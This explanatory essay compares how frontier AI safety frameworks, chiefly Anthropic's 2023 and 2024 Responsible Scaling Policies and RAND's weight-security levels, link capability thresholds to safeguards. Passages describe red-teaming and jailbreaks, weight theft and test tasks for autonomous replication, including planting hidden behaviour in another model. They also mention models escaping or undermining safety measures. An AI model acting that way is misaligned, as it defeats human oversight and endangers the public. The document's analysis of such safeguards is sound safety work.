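# How frontier safety frameworks separate capability thresholds from safeguard standards, 2023–2025

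## Hazard levels, safeguard levels and frontier safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what it will do if a model has them. "Frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. All three companies acted voluntarily and have since rewritten their policies.

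The frameworks deal with rare and very large harms. Anthropic (2023), in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, confined its commitments to events on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. It left bias, misinformation and similar faults to other work. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a comparison of the three policies as they stood in August 2024, lists the abilities of greatest concern: helping people build biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, replicating autonomously (a model copies itself to other servers and earns the money to keep running) and automating AI research. The policies usually group biological weapons with chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN).

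### The if-then form

Each framework centres on a rule that if a model can do X, protections Y must be in place. X is a capability threshold, meaning a level of ability, described in advance, at which the company judges its existing protections no longer enough. Google DeepMind's 2024 policy, for instance, had a threshold for a model "capable of significantly enabling a non-expert to develop known biothreats". Y consists of safeguards, which are any measures that lower the risk from a model (Google DeepMind's word is "mitigation"). If a company defines a whole set or level of safeguards that a model must have, this is a safeguard standard.

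To apply the conditional, a company first identifies a way a model could contribute to a catastrophe and describes the capability the model would need. It then designs tests for that capability and runs them during training, before release and after release. Testers have to elicit the model's best performance, because weak testing could make a dangerous model appear to fall below the threshold. If the results come close to the threshold, the company applies the safeguards. If the safeguards are not ready, the company is supposed to halt development or deployment, and all three early policies contained conditions for doing so.

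Conditional commitments are appealing partly because nobody has to settle in advance when, or whether, dangerous models will arrive. A company can continue working with models that fall well short of the threshold and adopt stricter safeguards only when the evidence calls for them. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that its goal was not to prohibit more powerful models but to make them safe to use. However, tests measure ability imprecisely, so a prudent company acts when a model approaches the threshold and does not wait for proof that the model has passed it. The company must then decide how close is close enough, which the commitment does not specify.

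In May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies agreed to adopt policies of this kind. Under the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company was to set out the thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, how it would choose and apply mitigations to stay within those thresholds, and what it would do if a model reached them, up to not developing or deploying the model at all. These are thresholds of risk, which a company could define with a list of capabilities or in some other way.

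### The biosafety precedent

Microbiologists had long since faced the task of matching protections to hazards, and they use two scales for it.

One scale, the risk groups, classifies organisms from 1 to 4 by the risk they pose to a healthy adult (Virginia Tech, *Risk Groups and Biosafety Levels*). In the 2013 edition of its guidelines on genetic research, the US National Institutes of Health put agents in Risk Group 2 if the diseases they cause are rarely serious and often preventable or treatable (NIH, 2013). An agent missing from the lists must be assessed, not assigned to Risk Group 1 by default.

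The other scale, biosafety levels BSL-1 to BSL-4, sets out a laboratory's working practices, equipment and building features, and each level includes the requirements of those below it. The *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2021), from the biosafety association ABSA International, shows how the requirements increase. At BSL-1, staff wear gloves, wash their hands and do not eat at the bench. At BSL-2, the laboratory also limits who may enter, and staff use a ventilated cabinet for any procedure that might cause splashes or aerosols. BSL-3 adds two sets of self-closing doors and an inward flow of air, and BSL-4 adds airlocks, sealed walls and full-body suits with their own air supply.

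People tend to treat the two scales as one because both have four steps. WHO, the United Nations health agency, called this a "misconception" in a draft of the fourth edition of its laboratory manual, and partly blamed how earlier editions had presented the two classifications. It explained that the actual risk also depends on the procedure and the competence of the staff. Choosing a biosafety level therefore requires a risk assessment, with the organism's risk group as a starting point. In a passage reproduced by UTHealth, a university health centre in Texas, the NIH rules make the matching level the default for certain genetic experiments, providing that those with Risk Group 2 agents will "usually" take place at Biosafety Level 2.

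The number of a pathogen's risk group can differ from the biosafety level recommended for working with it, as with *Burkholderia pseudomallei*, the bacterium that causes melioidosis. The standard American manual is CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*. According to ABSA International, that edition moved most handling of contaminated samples to BSL-3 but recommends BSL-2 for starting cultures from patient samples that may be infectious. The bacterium's risk group is the same for both tasks, so at least one of the two biosafety levels must differ from it.

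The manual, edited at CDC, the US public health agency, is advisory. It gives "protocol-driven risk assessment" as its core principle, on the grounds that no single document could foresee every combination of risk and protection. Using two scales with an assessment between them takes more work than using one, but it lets a laboratory fit its protections to what people actually do with an organism, and it lets experts revise either scale without changing the other. The same reasoning applies to AI, where a model has the same abilities whether fifty employees use it inside a company or it is sold to the public, but the risks differ.

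### Hazard and uplift

The companies look for uplift, meaning how much more a person can achieve with the model than with other available tools. The ability to recite facts about anthrax does not by itself make a model dangerous, because a library holds the same facts. Testers can estimate uplift by giving one group the model and another only the internet, then comparing their results on the same task.

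The size of the uplift depends on the baseline. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic compared its models with search engines and textbooks, and explicitly excluded other companies' advanced AI systems. Otherwise each developer could point to an equally dangerous rival product and conclude that its own added nothing, which Anthropic described as a "race to the bottom". The policy did allow the baseline to change for other reasons. If defences against biological or cyber attack improved, or if the dangerous information became widely available from sources other than AI, a model might later need weaker protections than it once did. A threshold defined by uplift therefore depends on both the model and the state of the world around it.

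*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that, as of August 2024, language models could give detailed advice relevant to a biological weapon, but this advice was not substantially better than what a search engine offered. This finding does not cover later models.

### Safeguards, theft and the RAND security levels

The frameworks contain two kinds of safeguards. Deployment safeguards are meant to prevent misuse by people who access a model through the company's own service. They include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, classifiers (smaller programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs) and account monitoring. Security safeguards protect the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, against theft or tampering.

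Theft matters so much because it defeats the deployment safeguards. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the company's filters or monitoring. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024), compares the cost of training a model with the cost of running it. Estimates put the training cost of OpenAI's GPT-4 at 78 million dollars and that of Google's Gemini Ultra at nearly 200 million, while running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The owner cannot recall a stolen copy, and RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which a leading model of its time had already leaked permanently.

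Much of the later discussion of weight security relies on a scale from the same report. RAND's researchers interviewed about thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, listed 38 ways to steal weights, and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each one. They then defined five security levels, each by the strongest attacker that a system at that level should stop. The levels are cumulative, and RAND suggested concrete measures for each.

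| Level | Attackers the system should stop | An example of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professionals who make opportunistic attempts with moderate effort | Weights only on servers, never on employees' own devices |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders such as disgruntled employees | Access to the weights only through software that makes copying harder |
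| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave the system |
| SL5 | The most capable nation-states in their top-priority operations | Weight storage on a completely isolated network |

RAND wrote that a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the attackers that its level is meant to stop. For SL5, it wrote only that one could plausibly claim the system would stop most such operations, and it judged that no company could reach that level in 2024. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop all attackers, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top state operation. The upper levels are therefore better read as informed targets than as tested specifications.

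Work on the five security levels has continued. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first revision of a standard for data centres at the highest level. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the five-level scheme from model weights to research know-how, which a thief can learn in a short conversation.

Like the biosafety levels, RAND's scale grades only protections, and it has no counterpart to the risk groups. RAND stated that its levels do not, by themselves, imply what security a given model needs, and left that decision to the companies and policymakers.

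### Rules, recommendations and judgments

Readers can compare frameworks by looking at how each company defines the hazard, how it defines the safeguard, and whether a fixed rule, a recommendation or a judgment links the two.

A biology laboratory classifies its hazards by risk group and its safeguards by biosafety level, and it links the two through a risk assessment, which starts from a default match and adjusts it by judgment. An AI company has more freedom because it writes all three parts itself. It can define a hazard by test scores, by the uplift a model gives to a certain kind of person, or by a scenario of harm. It can define a safeguard as a list of measures (multifactor authentication, a classifier, a limit on who may enter) or as a result (criminal groups will probably fail to steal the weights). A list is easy to check but may be inadequate, while a result states the actual goal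 but requires someone to show that the measures achieve it.

How a framework links capability thresholds to safeguards determines how firmly it binds the company. Under a fixed rule, an outsider who knows that a model has passed the threshold also knows which protections the company owes, though the rule may fit badly if the model differs from what its writers imagined. Under a recommendation, the framework names the expected protections, but the company may depart from them. If the framework leaves the choice to judgment, the protections remain undecided until the model exists, and the result then depends on the quality of the reasoning and on whether outsiders can see it.

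One demanding form of judgment is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Industries such as nuclear power and aviation have long used safety cases. The developer must show why the risk is acceptable, not just report that the listed measures are in place. Anthropic anticipated a similar requirement in 2023, when it wrote that its higher levels might require "affirmative evidence of a model's safety" but that developers generally could not provide such evidence at the time.

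Even a strict rule requires some judgment. Under "if X, then Y", a company must do Y only once somebody has decided that X is true, and when tests are imprecise, that can be the hardest decision of all. Outsiders find the decision even harder to follow when the hazard and the safeguard share a name, as they did in Anthropic's first policy, which loosely followed biosafety levels and used the same numbered label for both.

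## Anthropic's 2023 policy: one label for models and for measures

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023, introduced the AI Safety Level, or ASL. The idea of such a policy came from METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) treats a model's abilities and the developer's current protective measures as separate things to compare, but Anthropic's policy labelled both with the same ASL number.

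### The table of levels

Anthropic summarised its scheme in a table with separate columns for capabilities and measures. The version below is a paraphrase. In red-teaming, experts try to get harmful output from a model despite its safeguards, and a jailbreak is a trick that gets such output.

| Level | Dangerous capabilities | Containment measures (required to store the weights) | Deployment measures (required for internal or external use) |
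|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Obviously no risk of catastrophe, as with a 2018 language model or a chess program | None | None |
| ASL-2 (Anthropic's level in 2023) | Early signs of dangerous abilities, such as bioweapon information that a search engine would not find but that is too unreliable to use | Tests for ASL-3 warning signs during training; security against opportunistic attackers | Current good practice, such as published model descriptions, usage rules, refusal training and channels for reporting flaws |
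| ASL-3 (measures in preparation) | Low-level autonomous abilities, or a substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse | Security that non-state attackers are unlikely to defeat and that states can defeat only at significant expense; limits on who knows the training techniques; tests for ASL-4 warning signs | Automated detection of misuse, controls on internal use and time limits for fixing jailbreaks; intensive expert red-teaming of every form of access |
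| ASL-4 | To be defined before Anthropic trains ASL-3 models | Open | Open |
| ASL-5 and above | Open | Open | Open |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

The two columns of measures correspond to two sources of danger. Containment risks arise from merely possessing a powerful model, because a thief might use it to make weapons or it might escape while employees are working with it. Deployment risks arise from use by customers or people inside the company. Containment measures therefore governed when Anthropic could train or continue training a model, and deployment measures governed when anyone could use it. The two sets of measures roughly match security and deployment safeguards, although Anthropic also counted the tests for the next level's warning signs as containment.

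In principle, Anthropic could train and store an ASL-3 model with only the containment measures in place, as long as the model produced no output. But one of the deployment measures was to have experts red-team the model and fail. In the comments under *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a copy of the company's launch announcement on the forum LessWrong, a reader asked how anyone could red-team a model before it produced outputs. Anthropic listed red-teaming among the internal uses it would log and monitor, so it presumably meant to allow such tests, but it wrote no explicit exception.

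### Two triggers for one package

Anthropic called a model an "ASL-3 model" if it could do at least one of two things, immediately or after improvements that cost less than 1% as much as its original training. Such improvements included further training, better prompts and access to tools.

One trigger, misuse, applied if access to a model would substantially increase the risk of deliberate catastrophe by spreading abilities, lowering costs or enabling new methods of attack. Anthropic expected this risk to come first from non-state attackers such as terrorist and hacker groups, excluding about ten groups with the resources or backing of a state. It did not quantify a "substantial" increase. For each field, it planned to identify who might attack and how, then which abilities would help them too much, then which tests would reveal those abilities. It started with biology and acknowledged that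 experts disagreed at every step.

The other trigger was autonomous replication, for which Anthropic did set a numerical threshold. A model would meet it with a 50% success rate on a list of tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours. The model had ten tries at each task and passed if it succeeded at least once, because Anthropic thought developers could easily improve a model with a 10% success rate. The policy listed five tasks as examples and placeholders, including building a fake copy of Anthropic's own service to steal customers' access keys, writing a program that spreads to poorly secured computers, and planting a hidden behaviour in another language model. A model that passed three of the five would have met the threshold. Nobody would try to stop the model during the tests, so passing them would be much easier than surviving in the real world.

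A commenter under the launch announcement objected that Anthropic had defined "early signs" of the ability by the test score. If testers failed to elicit everything a model could do, the company could conclude that the model was by definition not ASL-3. The commenter suggested a rewording to separate the ability from its measurement. Anthropic had addressed part of this worry by requiring the best available elicitation methods, but the definition still depended on the score.

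Either trigger required all the ASL-3 measures, for both containment and deployment. Suppose a model passed the autonomy tasks but was no help to anyone planning an attack. Anthropic gave two reasons for protecting ASL-3 weights: a significant risk that a thief would use the model as a weapon, and a "small risk" that the model could survive and spread after later improvements. Only the second would apply to this model, but Anthropic would still have to secure the weights to the same standard. It would also need dozens of hours of red-teaming before release on each topic, including weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, and would have to keep the model's inputs and outputs for at least 30 days.

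Because of this bundling, the policy offered no way to match the protections to the particular danger. However, a single package is simpler to prepare and errs on the side of caution. The two kinds of ability also overlap, since several of the autonomy tasks were exercises in hacking, and a model that passed them might well be useful to criminals.

The misuse trigger also set a single threshold for different dangers. Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Scaling*, an analysis of the policy for the research group IAPS, argued that a significant increase in cyber misuse could look very different from one in biological misuse and would almost certainly call for different measures. They recommended separate thresholds, each with its own response. They also noted that Anthropic was already testing for autonomy, biology and cyber separately, as the published description of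 its Claude 3 models showed. The company's levels still combined these dangers in early 2024.

The bundle also made the levels easy to summarise incompletely. In a short speech in the UK in November 2023, Anthropic's chief executive described ASL-3 as the point at which models become operationally useful for catastrophic misuse in CBRN areas (Amodei, 2023, *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*). He presented autonomous systems as a new concern at ASL-4 and did not mention that autonomy could also trigger ASL-3. Listeners could not have learned about this second trigger from the number alone.

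### From a test result to a pause

Anthropic set its tests to trigger somewhat below the level of ability that worried the company, so a model could meet the ASL-3 test without having reached that level. Anthropic aimed for a sixfold buffer in "effective compute", a measure of training effort that also accounts for better methods, and promised to test after every fourfold increase and at least every three months.

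Once a model triggered a test, Anthropic had to activate the next level's containment measures before it continued training. If they were not ready, it had to pause and investigate, and the company itself judged whether the model was close to the next level or had passed it. It could resume with new tests if it found the old ones too conservative and confirmed that the model was not close. If the model was close, training had to wait for the measures. If the model had already passed the level, Anthropic would lock down access to the weights, and senior staff would decide whether to delete them.

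Anthropic could also change the rule, but any revision needed approval from its board after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees. A later commenter under the launch announcement pointed out that the duty to pause would therefore last only until the company revised its policy. Anthropic also reserved the option of loosening its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for instance if a rogue state's reckless development threatened imminent catastrophe. An early critique, *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, called this a "white knight clause that kills commitments". The wording is harsh, given that Anthropic said it would loosen the rules only in consultation with governments, but Anthropic would still have made the decision itself.

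### What the number referred to

Near the start of the policy, Anthropic defined its levels as "a series of AI capability thresholds", each requiring stricter measures than the one before. Three pages later, in footnote 4, however, it said it intended "ASL-N" primarily to mean a set of safety measures, as a biosafety level does. It added that it was "colloquially useful" to apply the label to a model whose capabilities merited those measures.

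The rest of the document treats the second use as more than colloquial. Anthropic classified Claude 2, its leading model at the time, as ASL-2, and the two triggers formally define "an ASL-3 model". It also wrote that ASL-3 was meant to characterise a model's "underlying knowledge and abilities", whether or not safety training kept the model from using them. Anthropic also blurred the distinction in its biosafety comparison, writing that the highest biosafety levels "include specific dangerous pathogens", although those levels grade laboratories, not organisms.

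Anthropic first assessed what a model could do without safeguards because anyone who stole the weights could almost certainly remove the refusal training for less than 1% of the training cost. Refusal training therefore could not make a dangerous model count as safe. The red-teaming required before release would then check whether the safeguards worked, with experts testing the model under realistic conditions and with its refusals and misuse detection in place.

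Footnote 5 let the required protections fall as the world's defences improved. Anthropic wrote there that a model meriting ASL-3 measures "might later be reduced to ASL-2", although the model's abilities would not have changed. The two passages are compatible only if a level describes what a model's abilities merit in a particular state of the world, rather than a property of the model alone or a set of measures.

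Anderson-Samways and colleagues found a similar problem in Anthropic's early sketch of ASL-4. One suggested criterion was that AI had become the primary source of national security risk in a major area, such as biological weapons. They calculated that if the biological risk from other sources rose to 10% a year, the risk from AI would have to rise as high before ASL-4 applied. If the other risks fell far enough, ASL-4 could apply even though the risk from AI had not changed. Better defences could therefore move a model down from ASL-3 or up towards ASL-4, depending on which risks they reduced.

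Anderson-Samways and colleagues proposed absolute limits instead, based on what other industries tolerate for accidents that kill at least a thousand people. They tentatively suggested a limit for ASL-4 somewhere between one such event in 10,000 years and one in 10 billion years, and a limit a hundred times lower for ASL-3. A company would compare these limits with the risk before any mitigation. This would remove the moving baseline, but they acknowledged that very small probabilities are hard to estimate.

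### The promise to define the next level

Anthropic did not try to define every level in 2023, because it expected such definitions to become outdated. It promised instead to define each level before it first trained models at the level below, so it had to define ASL-4 before it first trained ASL-3 models. "First trained" meant continuing to train a model after it had triggered the ASL-3 tests. Anthropic listed this commitment among the ASL-3 containment measures, so the safeguards for ASL-3 included describing the hazard at ASL-4.

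Because models and measures shared a label, a promise to "define ASL-4" could cover the dangerous capabilities, the protections, or both. In the policy's detailed text, Anthropic committed to defining the capabilities and the tests for their warning signs. In the launch announcement, however, it said that the ASL-4 *measures* were not yet written and committed to writing them before it reached ASL-3. Amodei told the summit only that ASL-4 must be "rigorously defined" by then. An outsider checking whether Anthropic had kept the promise would first have had to decide which version to check against.

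The difference mattered because the protections looked much harder to specify than the capabilities. In its provisional sketch of ASL-4, Anthropic called for security that would make theft prohibitively costly even for states, and for an "affirmative case" that its models would not try to undermine its safety measures. The company expected the security alone to require new research and several years of planning.

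### How much the shared number obscured

Anthropic's 2023 policy separated hazards from safeguards, giving them different table columns and headings, and a footnote explained that the ASL label applied to both models and measures. The ASL-3 chapter set out what made a model dangerous and what the company would then do. The label was also clear whenever a noun followed it, as when Amodei spoke of achieving "ASL-3 safety measures by the time we have ASL-3 models".

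Because Anthropic used the same ASL number for models and for safeguards, a single number could not show when the two differed. In its table, Anthropic marked ASL-2 as "our current safety level". This could mean that its models showed only early signs of danger or that its protections met the ASL-2 list, and one could be true without the other. A commenter under the launch announcement suspected that the company had not yet implemented all the ASL-2 security measures. The commenter noted that the security appendix said what "labs should" do, and that Anthropic had no bug bounty (a scheme that pays outsiders for finding flaws) although the appendix recommended one. A cautious company could also protect an ASL-2 model with ASL-3 measures.

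Using the same number for models and measures also made it seem true by definition that the safeguards matched the hazard. An ASL-3 model needs ASL-3 measures by definition, but whether those measures are enough is a factual question. *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* argued that the measures were "ungrounded" because Anthropic had never stated how much risk it would accept. It also argued that ASL-3 security would leave a significant chance of theft by Russia or China, and Anthropic had itself conceded that a state could steal the weights at significant expense. Separate names for models and measures would not have answered that criticism, but they would have made the gap between the hazard and the safeguards easier to see.

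None of these early critics objected to using one label for both models and measures. The same critique refers to "a system classified as ASL-3" and to ASL-3 mitigation measures, and its meaning is clear each time. Anthropic began to separate the terms in May 2024, when its *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* used "Red Line Capabilities" for the hazard and "ASL-3 Standard" for the measures. That October, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) formally defined ASL Standards as sets of measures.

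## Anthropic's October 2024 revision: thresholds separated from safeguards

On 15 October 2024, Anthropic replaced its first policy with version 2.0. It narrowed the term "ASL" to mean groups of technical and operational safeguards, where the term had "previously also referred to models", according to the changelog. Anthropic also introduced the term Capability Threshold for a level of capability at which it must upgrade its protections, and Required Safeguards for the standards it must meet once a model reaches that threshold.

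Anthropic made the change so that it could aim safeguards at specific capabilities instead of broad classes of model. Under the 2023 policy, a model that met either of two triggers needed every ASL-3 measure, including measures that had little to do with the danger it posed. Anthropic called the new principle proportional protection in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024). The company wanted to reserve its strictest safeguards for the riskiest models and have more freedom with the others.

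Version 2.0 also splits each ASL Standard into a Deployment Standard, which covers use by both customers and employees, and a Security Standard. Anthropic can raise one without the other, so it could hold a model to ASL-3 for security and ASL-2 for deployment. In October 2024, all of Anthropic's models were still under ASL-2 for both.

### Which threshold requires which standard

Anthropic set two thresholds and put a third ability under observation.

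| Area | What a model would have to be able to do | Required Safeguards in October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them | ASL-3 Deployment Standard and ASL-3 Security Standard |
| AI research and development | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, or dramatically accelerate AI progress | At least the ASL-3 Security Standard, with more expected |
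| Cyber operations (no threshold) | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive cyberattacks | None; continuing assessment |

A fixed rule links the columns. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a later review by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, likewise describes the old policy as pairing capability levels with the mitigations they required.

A threshold may raise only one of the two standards, because dangerous abilities can cause harm by different routes. Someone who wants help with a nerve agent can ask the model through Anthropic's service, or can steal the weights and run a copy themselves. Deployment safeguards block the first route and security safeguards block the second, so a model above the CBRN threshold needs both.

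Anthropic worried that a model could speed up AI research so much that new dangers would arrive faster than anyone could assess them. It did not explain why it left the Deployment Standard off the AI research threshold, but the safeguards it chose fit this concern. Filters against weapons questions do not reduce this risk, and much of the acceleration might come from the developer's own use of the model. Theft still matters, because a rival or a state with a copy could use it to accelerate its own research.

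Anthropic expected to strengthen those safeguards. It thought it would need security against state-level thieves, especially in the case of dramatic acceleration. It also expected to require "a strong affirmative case" about the risk of models pursuing misaligned goals, meaning goals their developers did not intend. It fixed only the minimum safeguards for AI research and postponed the exact requirements until its models came closer to the threshold. This was the only threshold at which Anthropic used its new freedom to raise one standard without the other.

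For CBRN weapons, the revised policy defines the comparison behind the threshold more precisely than the 2023 policy did. Testers compare what potential attackers could achieve with full access to the model with what they could achieve using the online resources available in 2023. They assume that the attackers have funding and up to a year, but start without specialist knowledge. Specifying 2023 fixes a baseline that could move under the first policy, though Anthropic conceded that the comparison is hard to make in practice.

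Anthropic has not published the exact threshold. It wrote that it was uncertain how to choose a specific one, so it kept a confidential list of the CBRN abilities that would lead it to strengthen its safeguards. It planned to share the list with government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The public has only a general definition, which Anthropic worded in two ways. The policy's summary table refers to help with making or obtaining weapons *and* deploying them, while the appendix refers to obtaining, producing *or* deploying them. A model that helped with production alone would meet only the appendix's definition.

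The October 2024 revision removed the trigger for cyberattacks, which the 2023 policy had covered under misuse. Anthropic separated cyberattacks from biological weapons, as Anderson-Samways and colleagues had recommended, but of these two areas, it set a threshold only for the one that includes biology. It explained that the right cyber threshold was unclear and that defenders might use the same abilities, which could make stronger safeguards unnecessary. It promised to consult experts, test models before or after release, and record notable results. Strong hacking ability alone would therefore not have required any ASL-3 measure. Anthropic also considered highly persuasive models, but judged that it did not yet understand the risk well enough to make commitments.

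### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic quantified "dramatic acceleration" in terms of effective compute. A model would pass the threshold if Anthropic observed or projected that the effective compute of the world's most capable model would grow as much in one year as it had in an average two years between early 2018 and early 2024.

To estimate the average, Anthropic multiplied three yearly growth rates. The computing power used to train leading models had grown about 4.2 times a year. More efficient algorithms had contributed the equivalent of another 2.8 times, and improvements made after the main training another 3 times:

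4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35

This growth compounds, so two average years amount to 35 × 35 = 1,225. Anthropic rounded this down to about 1,000, which is more cautious because it makes the threshold slightly easier to reach.

Anthropic cited published estimates for the first two rates, but the factor of 3 was its own informal guess, and squaring magnifies any error in it. With a factor of 2, the yearly average would be about 24 and the threshold about 550.

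Meeting the threshold also requires more than a doubling of research productivity. Suppose AI researchers doubled the pace of improvement in algorithms and in post-training methods, while computing power continued to grow 4.2 times a year. The two improved factors would contribute (2.8 × 3)² ≈ 71, for a total of 4.2 × 71, or about 300, which is less than a third of the threshold. To reach 1,225 without faster growth in computing power, the two factors together would have to contribute about 290 in a year instead of the usual 8.4. In April 2026 Anthropic confirmed that similar wording in a later version referred to a doubling of overall progress in AI capabilities, not of researchers' productivity.

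The figure is an awkward capability threshold because it describes the speed of a whole field. If companies suddenly bought far more chips, effective compute could jump with little help from AI researchers of any kind. A model able to cause the acceleration might also exist for months before anyone observed the result, which is presumably why Anthropic allowed for projections. The other way to pass the threshold, automating an entry-level researcher's job, depends on the model itself, and Anthropic planned to assess it with representative tasks.

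### Replication becomes a checkpoint

Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, success on autonomy tasks of two to eight hours triggered all the ASL-3 measures. In version 2.0, a model that can carry out "a wide range" of software engineering tasks of that length reaches what Anthropic calls a checkpoint, which does not automatically trigger a higher standard.

Once a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic was committed to testing for the full AI research threshold, specifying the safeguards for that threshold in more detail, and considering thresholds for other risks. It aimed to have met the ASL-3 Security Standard by then, or to be close to meeting it. If a model fell short of the checkpoint, Anthropic could rule out the higher threshold without testing for it separately, because a model that cannot do a few hours of engineering alone cannot replace a researcher.

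Anthropic explained in the changelog that it had adopted the old trigger to have some threshold while it learned more about the threats. It now believed that these abilities, at the level it had first considered, "would not necessitate the ASL-3 standard". This is plausible because the 2023 tasks were much easier than surviving in the real world, but Anthropic gave no test results or detailed argument for its change of mind.

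A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* found the change unsettling. In the commenter's view, Anthropic had replaced a trigger at the precursors of replication with one at automated AI research, a far more dangerous ability. The commenter also complained that Anthropic had not committed to any particular action at the checkpoint, which is an overstatement, since the company did commit to further tests and a revision of the policy. But version 2.0 does leave a gap, because it has no threshold for replication itself. A model that could copy itself and earn money, but could not do research, would have reached only the checkpoint.

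### The Capability Report

Under version 2.0, Anthropic assesses the hazard and the safeguards separately and writes a report on each. It first runs a quick check of whether a model is "notably more capable" than the last one it fully tested. A model meets this standard if it has at least four times the effective compute, or if six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and prompting methods have accumulated. If neither applies, Anthropic need not test further, but its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, can still order a full assessment.

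Anthropic found that the old three-month interval between tests led teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality. In the policy's first year, the company finished one round of testing three days late.

In the full assessment, the staff must show that the model is unlikely to reach any threshold, barring surprising advances in widely accessible ways of improving it. Their case has several parts:

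- They identify the most likely and most serious threats: who might act, by what route, which missing ability now holds them back, and what harm would follow. They must also argue that they have not overlooked a substantial danger.
- They run tests that give strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills, and check that low scores reflect the model's ability and not a badly designed test.
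- They try to get the model's best performance, with the tools, fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could afford.
- They forecast informally whether better methods or further training would raise the results before the next round.

For the third of these tasks, testers again use versions of the model without refusal training or other mechanisms that could hide its abilities. The Capability Report therefore describes what the model could do if misused. The other report covers how well the released product resists misuse.

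The obvious risk in such a report is that poor elicitation leads it to underestimate a model's capabilities. When Anthropic reviewed its first year, it found that some tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or sampling many answers and keeping the best. It judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low. It also found that one set of tests had not been designed to establish the sixfold safety buffer that the 2023 policy called for. Version 2.0 contains no fixed buffer because Anthropic considered the science of testing too immature to determine how large one should be.

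The finished report goes to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a role co-founder Jared Kaplan took over with the new policy. They decide whether the company has shown that the model is far enough from the thresholds. Before release, they must inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but they do not need approval from either. Anthropic also promised to seek comments from inside and outside the company. It would generally use these to improve its later methods, but in high-stakes cases it would "likely" seek them before the decision.

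The October 2024 revision requires Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless the company can show that the model is far enough below it. Uncertainty therefore leads to stronger safeguards, whereas under the 2023 policy a model stayed at ASL-2 unless it triggered a test. Anthropic had sketched this default in May 2024, and in October it warned that there might be a long period in which it could not rule out the danger even though models were not demonstrably close to a threshold. Outsiders who see Anthropic apply ASL-3 safeguards therefore cannot infer that the model has the dangerous ability.

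### The ASL-3 Deployment Standard

To meet this standard, Anthropic must show that its safeguards hold up against persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question. Anthropic set seven criteria for itself:

1. Map the threats and the routes by which someone could catastrophically misuse the released model, and revise the map over time.
2. Build defences in layers, so that one layer can catch what another misses.
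3. Show by red-teaming that attackers with realistic access and resources are highly unlikely to obtain, with any consistency, information that greatly increases their ability to cause a catastrophe.
4. Find and fix jailbreaks and other breaches quickly enough that the system as a whole does not meaningfully help an attacker.
5. State in advance what evidence would show that the risk is within the accepted range, and review the system against it regularly.
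6. Set conditions for giving trusted users a version with fewer safeguards, and show that other controls, such as vetting and monitoring, offer equivalent assurance.
7. Document how the model meets all these criteria when it runs on another company's platform.

The revised safeguard standards mostly set results to achieve, whereas the 2023 policy listed measures to take. They no longer require dozens of hours of red-teaming on each topic or storage of inputs and outputs for at least 30 days. Anthropic explained that a sensible pass mark for red-teaming depends on how well the company monitors use and how fast it fixes jailbreaks. This is reasonable, because a jailbreak that works for an hour does less harm than one that works for a month. But it also means that nobody can judge the red-teaming result without knowing about the other defences.

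The first policy required experts to red-team a model before anyone could use it, even though red-teaming itself involves using the model. Anthropic resolved this with the criterion on trusted users, which allows access controls and monitoring instead of a passed red-teaming test for internal use, safety testing and use by sufficiently trusted outsiders.

Anthropic noted that a model with public weights might never meet the red-teaming criterion, because users could easily remove its safeguards by fine-tuning. The same applies if a company lets untrusted users fine-tune a model without supervision.

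This criterion also uses a different baseline from the CBRN threshold. Anthropic measures the hazard against the online resources of 2023, but red-teamers measure what gets past the safeguards against "other available tools", with no date specified. As other tools improve, a leak of the same information would count for less. Anthropic did not specify whether these tools include rival AI models, although in 2023 it had excluded advanced ones from its baseline.

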